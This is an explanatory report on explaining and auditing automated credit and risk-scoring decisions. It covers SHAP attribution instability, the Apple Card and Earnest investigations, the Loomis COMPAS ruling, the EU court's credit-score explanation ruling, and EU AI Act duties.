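### Reasons for refusing a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles refused applicants to an explanation. Regulation B requires the lender to give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, and a low score is not a sufficient reason. The official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors that the scoring system used, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The 2026 rule changed other parts of the regulation but left this duty in place.

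Local attributions suit this task well. The commentary accepts several ways to choose the reasons and describes two. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The table uses an invented applicant who has 90 points and needs 110 to pass.

| | Income | Payment history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 40 | 50 |
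| Average points, all applicants | 60 | 80 |
| Average points, applicants who just passed | 55 | 55 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 20 | 30 |
| Shortfall against those who just passed | 15 | 5 |

One method gives payment history as the main reason, and the other gives income. For a score that adds points, these shortfalls are the marginal SHAP values with the sign reversed, computed with a different reference distribution for each method. So the regulation allows more than one answer to why a model refused someone. The lender needs attributions for each applicant, since a factor that matters little overall may be decisive for one person.

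Retraining the model can also change the reason. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses annual income and the debt-to-income ratio, which typically have a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85 in absolute value. Across 20 training runs, SHAP could rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half, so the reason in the lender's notice would depend on the random seed.

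The table shows how this could affect one applicant. Two training runs produce scores that start at 600 and add or subtract points for each standard deviation from the average. The applicant's income is one standard deviation below average, and their debt ratio is one standard deviation above. The pass mark is 580.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Points per standard deviation of income | +30 | +10 |
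| Points per standard deviation of debt ratio | −10 | −30 |
| Applicant's score | 560 | 560 |
| SHAP value of income | −30 | −10 |
| SHAP value of debt ratio | −10 | −30 |
| Score if the applicant cuts the debt ratio to the average | 570 | 590 |

If income and the debt ratio are correlated at −0.8, the two models' scores are correlated at 0.95. Both models refuse this applicant, but for different main reasons. The practical advice also differs, because paying off debts would be enough to pass under the second model but not under the first.

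Each explanation is accurate for the model it describes, so the instability does not by itself make a notice false. A notice that lists both factors would be less arbitrary. But the lender should compute the reasons from the model that refused the applicant, not from an average over training runs.

### Two investigations of lenders

In November 2019, users of the Apple Card complained that its issuer, Goldman Sachs, had given men much higher credit limits than their wives. New York's Department of Financial Services examined records, interviewed people who complained, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found that women and men with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes. The department found no evidence of intentional discrimination or disparate impact, but it criticised the bank's customer service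 and lack of transparency.

The main statistical evidence was a comparison of applicants' outcomes, not a ranking of the model's inputs. Comparing similar applicants is a reasonable way to look for different treatment, but on its own it can miss a disparate impact because it leaves out any gap caused by the characteristics used to match people. In the overdraft example, men and women with the same income get the same decision, but women are approved less often overall.

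The investigators also asked why the bank had made particular decisions. The bank could point to factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments. Spouses who share their finances can still have different credit histories. Local attributions could help a lender give such answers, but the department's conclusion about discrimination did not depend on them.

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, failed to test its models for disparate impact, and gave some refused applicants inaccurate reasons. These are allegations,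 not court findings. The settlement required better testing and oversight.

The case concerned how particular inputs and rules affected groups, and the published allegations did not rest on a feature ranking. A ranking could have shown how heavily the model used the college default rate, but investigators would still have needed to know who attends which colleges to connect that rate with race. Participants in the lending experiment by Goyal and colleagues lacked this kind of information.

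### The Loomis case

The best-known court decision on COMPAS is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned that rating when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by supervision.

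Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He objected that the formula was secret, that the score described groups rather than him, and that it took gender into account. The court ruled against him but restricted how judges may use the tool.

The court accepted that Northpointe did not disclose how it weighs the factors. But Loomis had the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, so he could check those answers and dispute the resulting score. Such checks protect a defendant against wrong inputs much better than against an unfair formula. A defendant assessed by the three-input risk score from the earlier examples could confirm their age and number of priors without discovering that the score adds 0.1 for being Black.

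The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed it was a factor in the risk calculation. The state replied that the tool assesses men and women in the same way, then compares each person with others of the same gender. The court did not settle which account was right. It accepted that using gender made the tool more accurate, and found that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender in sentencing him.

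An attribution for gender would depend on which output the auditor explained. Suppose the state was right, and a raw score is higher than 65% of men's scores and 85% of women's. A man with this raw score gets a 7 ("medium") on the final scale, and a woman gets a 9 ("high"). Gender has no effect on the raw score, so its marginal SHAP value for that score is zero, but it does affect the final score.

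The court's argument about accuracy fits Loomis's account better than the state's. If men reoffend more often than women, a model that uses gender to predict risk can be more accurate. Comparing each person only with their own gender removes much of that difference from the final score, so the man and the woman in the example get different labels despite having the same predicted risk. The Broward County data have a similar pattern, since police rearrest women less often than the tool's flags imply. Separate comparison groups could explain this, but so could other features of the tool.

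The court also considered race, citing ProPublica's analysis from less than two months earlier and Northpointe's objection to it. It did not decide whether COMPAS discriminates, but it required the reports given to judges to warn that some studies had questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The reports must also warn that the formula is secret, that scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

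Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may consider it when deciding whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community, but it can't be the deciding factor. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

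Loomis did not bring an equal protection claim, so the court did not rule on whether using gender in this way violates the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment. It also declined to judge the scientific reliability of the studies it cited. In 2017 the US Supreme Court decided not to hear the case.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and received few answers. Yet they had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief, when, Abrahamson wrote, "the court needed all the help it could get." Attributions computed on the real tool could have resolved the dispute about gender in the formula, but they could not have shown what influenced the sentencing judge, which Loomis had to prove.

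### Explaining a credit score in the EU

The EU's highest court has gone further in requiring companies to explain automated decisions. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She sought an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

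The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The court's summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Providing an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

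Attributions can cover part of this by showing which data affected a score and by how much. But a list of SHAP values does not directly show what would change the decision. In the first training run above, income has a value of −30 and the debt ratio −10. The applicant would learn more from hearing that an income two thirds of a standard deviation higher would have raised the score from 560 to the pass mark of 580. If a model's inputs interact, the company has to rerun the model with altered data to find out what would change the decision.

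The same procedure would reveal direct reliance on sex if the company changed only the applicant's recorded sex. It would not reveal a group disparity, because she has a right to information about her own case but not about other people's results.

The ruling also treats trade secrets differently than *Loomis* does. A company that wants to protect its formula must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law cannot set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

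### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, a category that includes credit assessment and some law enforcement uses. Developers must examine their training and test data for possible biases and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. A SHAP ranking describes only the finished model, so it can't replace a check of the data.

To check for racial bias, a developer usually needs data on race, which the GDPR restricts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the existing permission to use such data. It now covers developers and users of other AI systems as well as organisations that use high-risk ones. The new artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets out the conditions:

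- The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must not be good enough.
- The organisation must secure the data, limit who can see them, and not pass them to others.
- It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It must record why it needed them.

The special categories include racial or ethnic origin but not sex or age, which are ordinary personal data under the GDPR. The permission helps developers of high-risk systems meet their existing duty to check for bias, but the article creates no such duty for anyone else.

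Developers of high-risk systems must also tell the organisations that use them about accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable SHAP rankings are a "known and foreseeable circumstance" that developers must disclose. This is plausible if the system shows users the ranking as an explanation, or if users rely on it to check for discrimination. It is less convincing if an outside auditor computes the ranking, because instability across retrained models does not make the deployed system's predictions less reliable.

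For many kinds of high-risk system, people significantly affected by a decision based on the system have a right to a clear explanation of its role and the main elements of the decision. As in the Austrian case, attributions could supply part of this explanation, but it must also cover what the lender or official did with the model's output.

The 2026 amendment delayed many of these duties. The table combines dates from *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an information page about the amendment, and *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick.

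| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Wider permission to use sensitive data for bias checks | In force since July 27, 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as credit assessment | December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026 |
| The same duties for systems already on the market by then | Only if someone substantially modifies the system afterwards |
| Systems intended for use by public authorities | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

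It is less clear whether the right to an explanation is also delayed until December 2027, since it is in a different chapter from the duties on developers. The GDPR right that the Austrian customer used already applies. If a private lender's credit model is on the market before December 2027 and nobody substantially modifies it afterwards, it could stay outside the new high-risk duties indefinitely.
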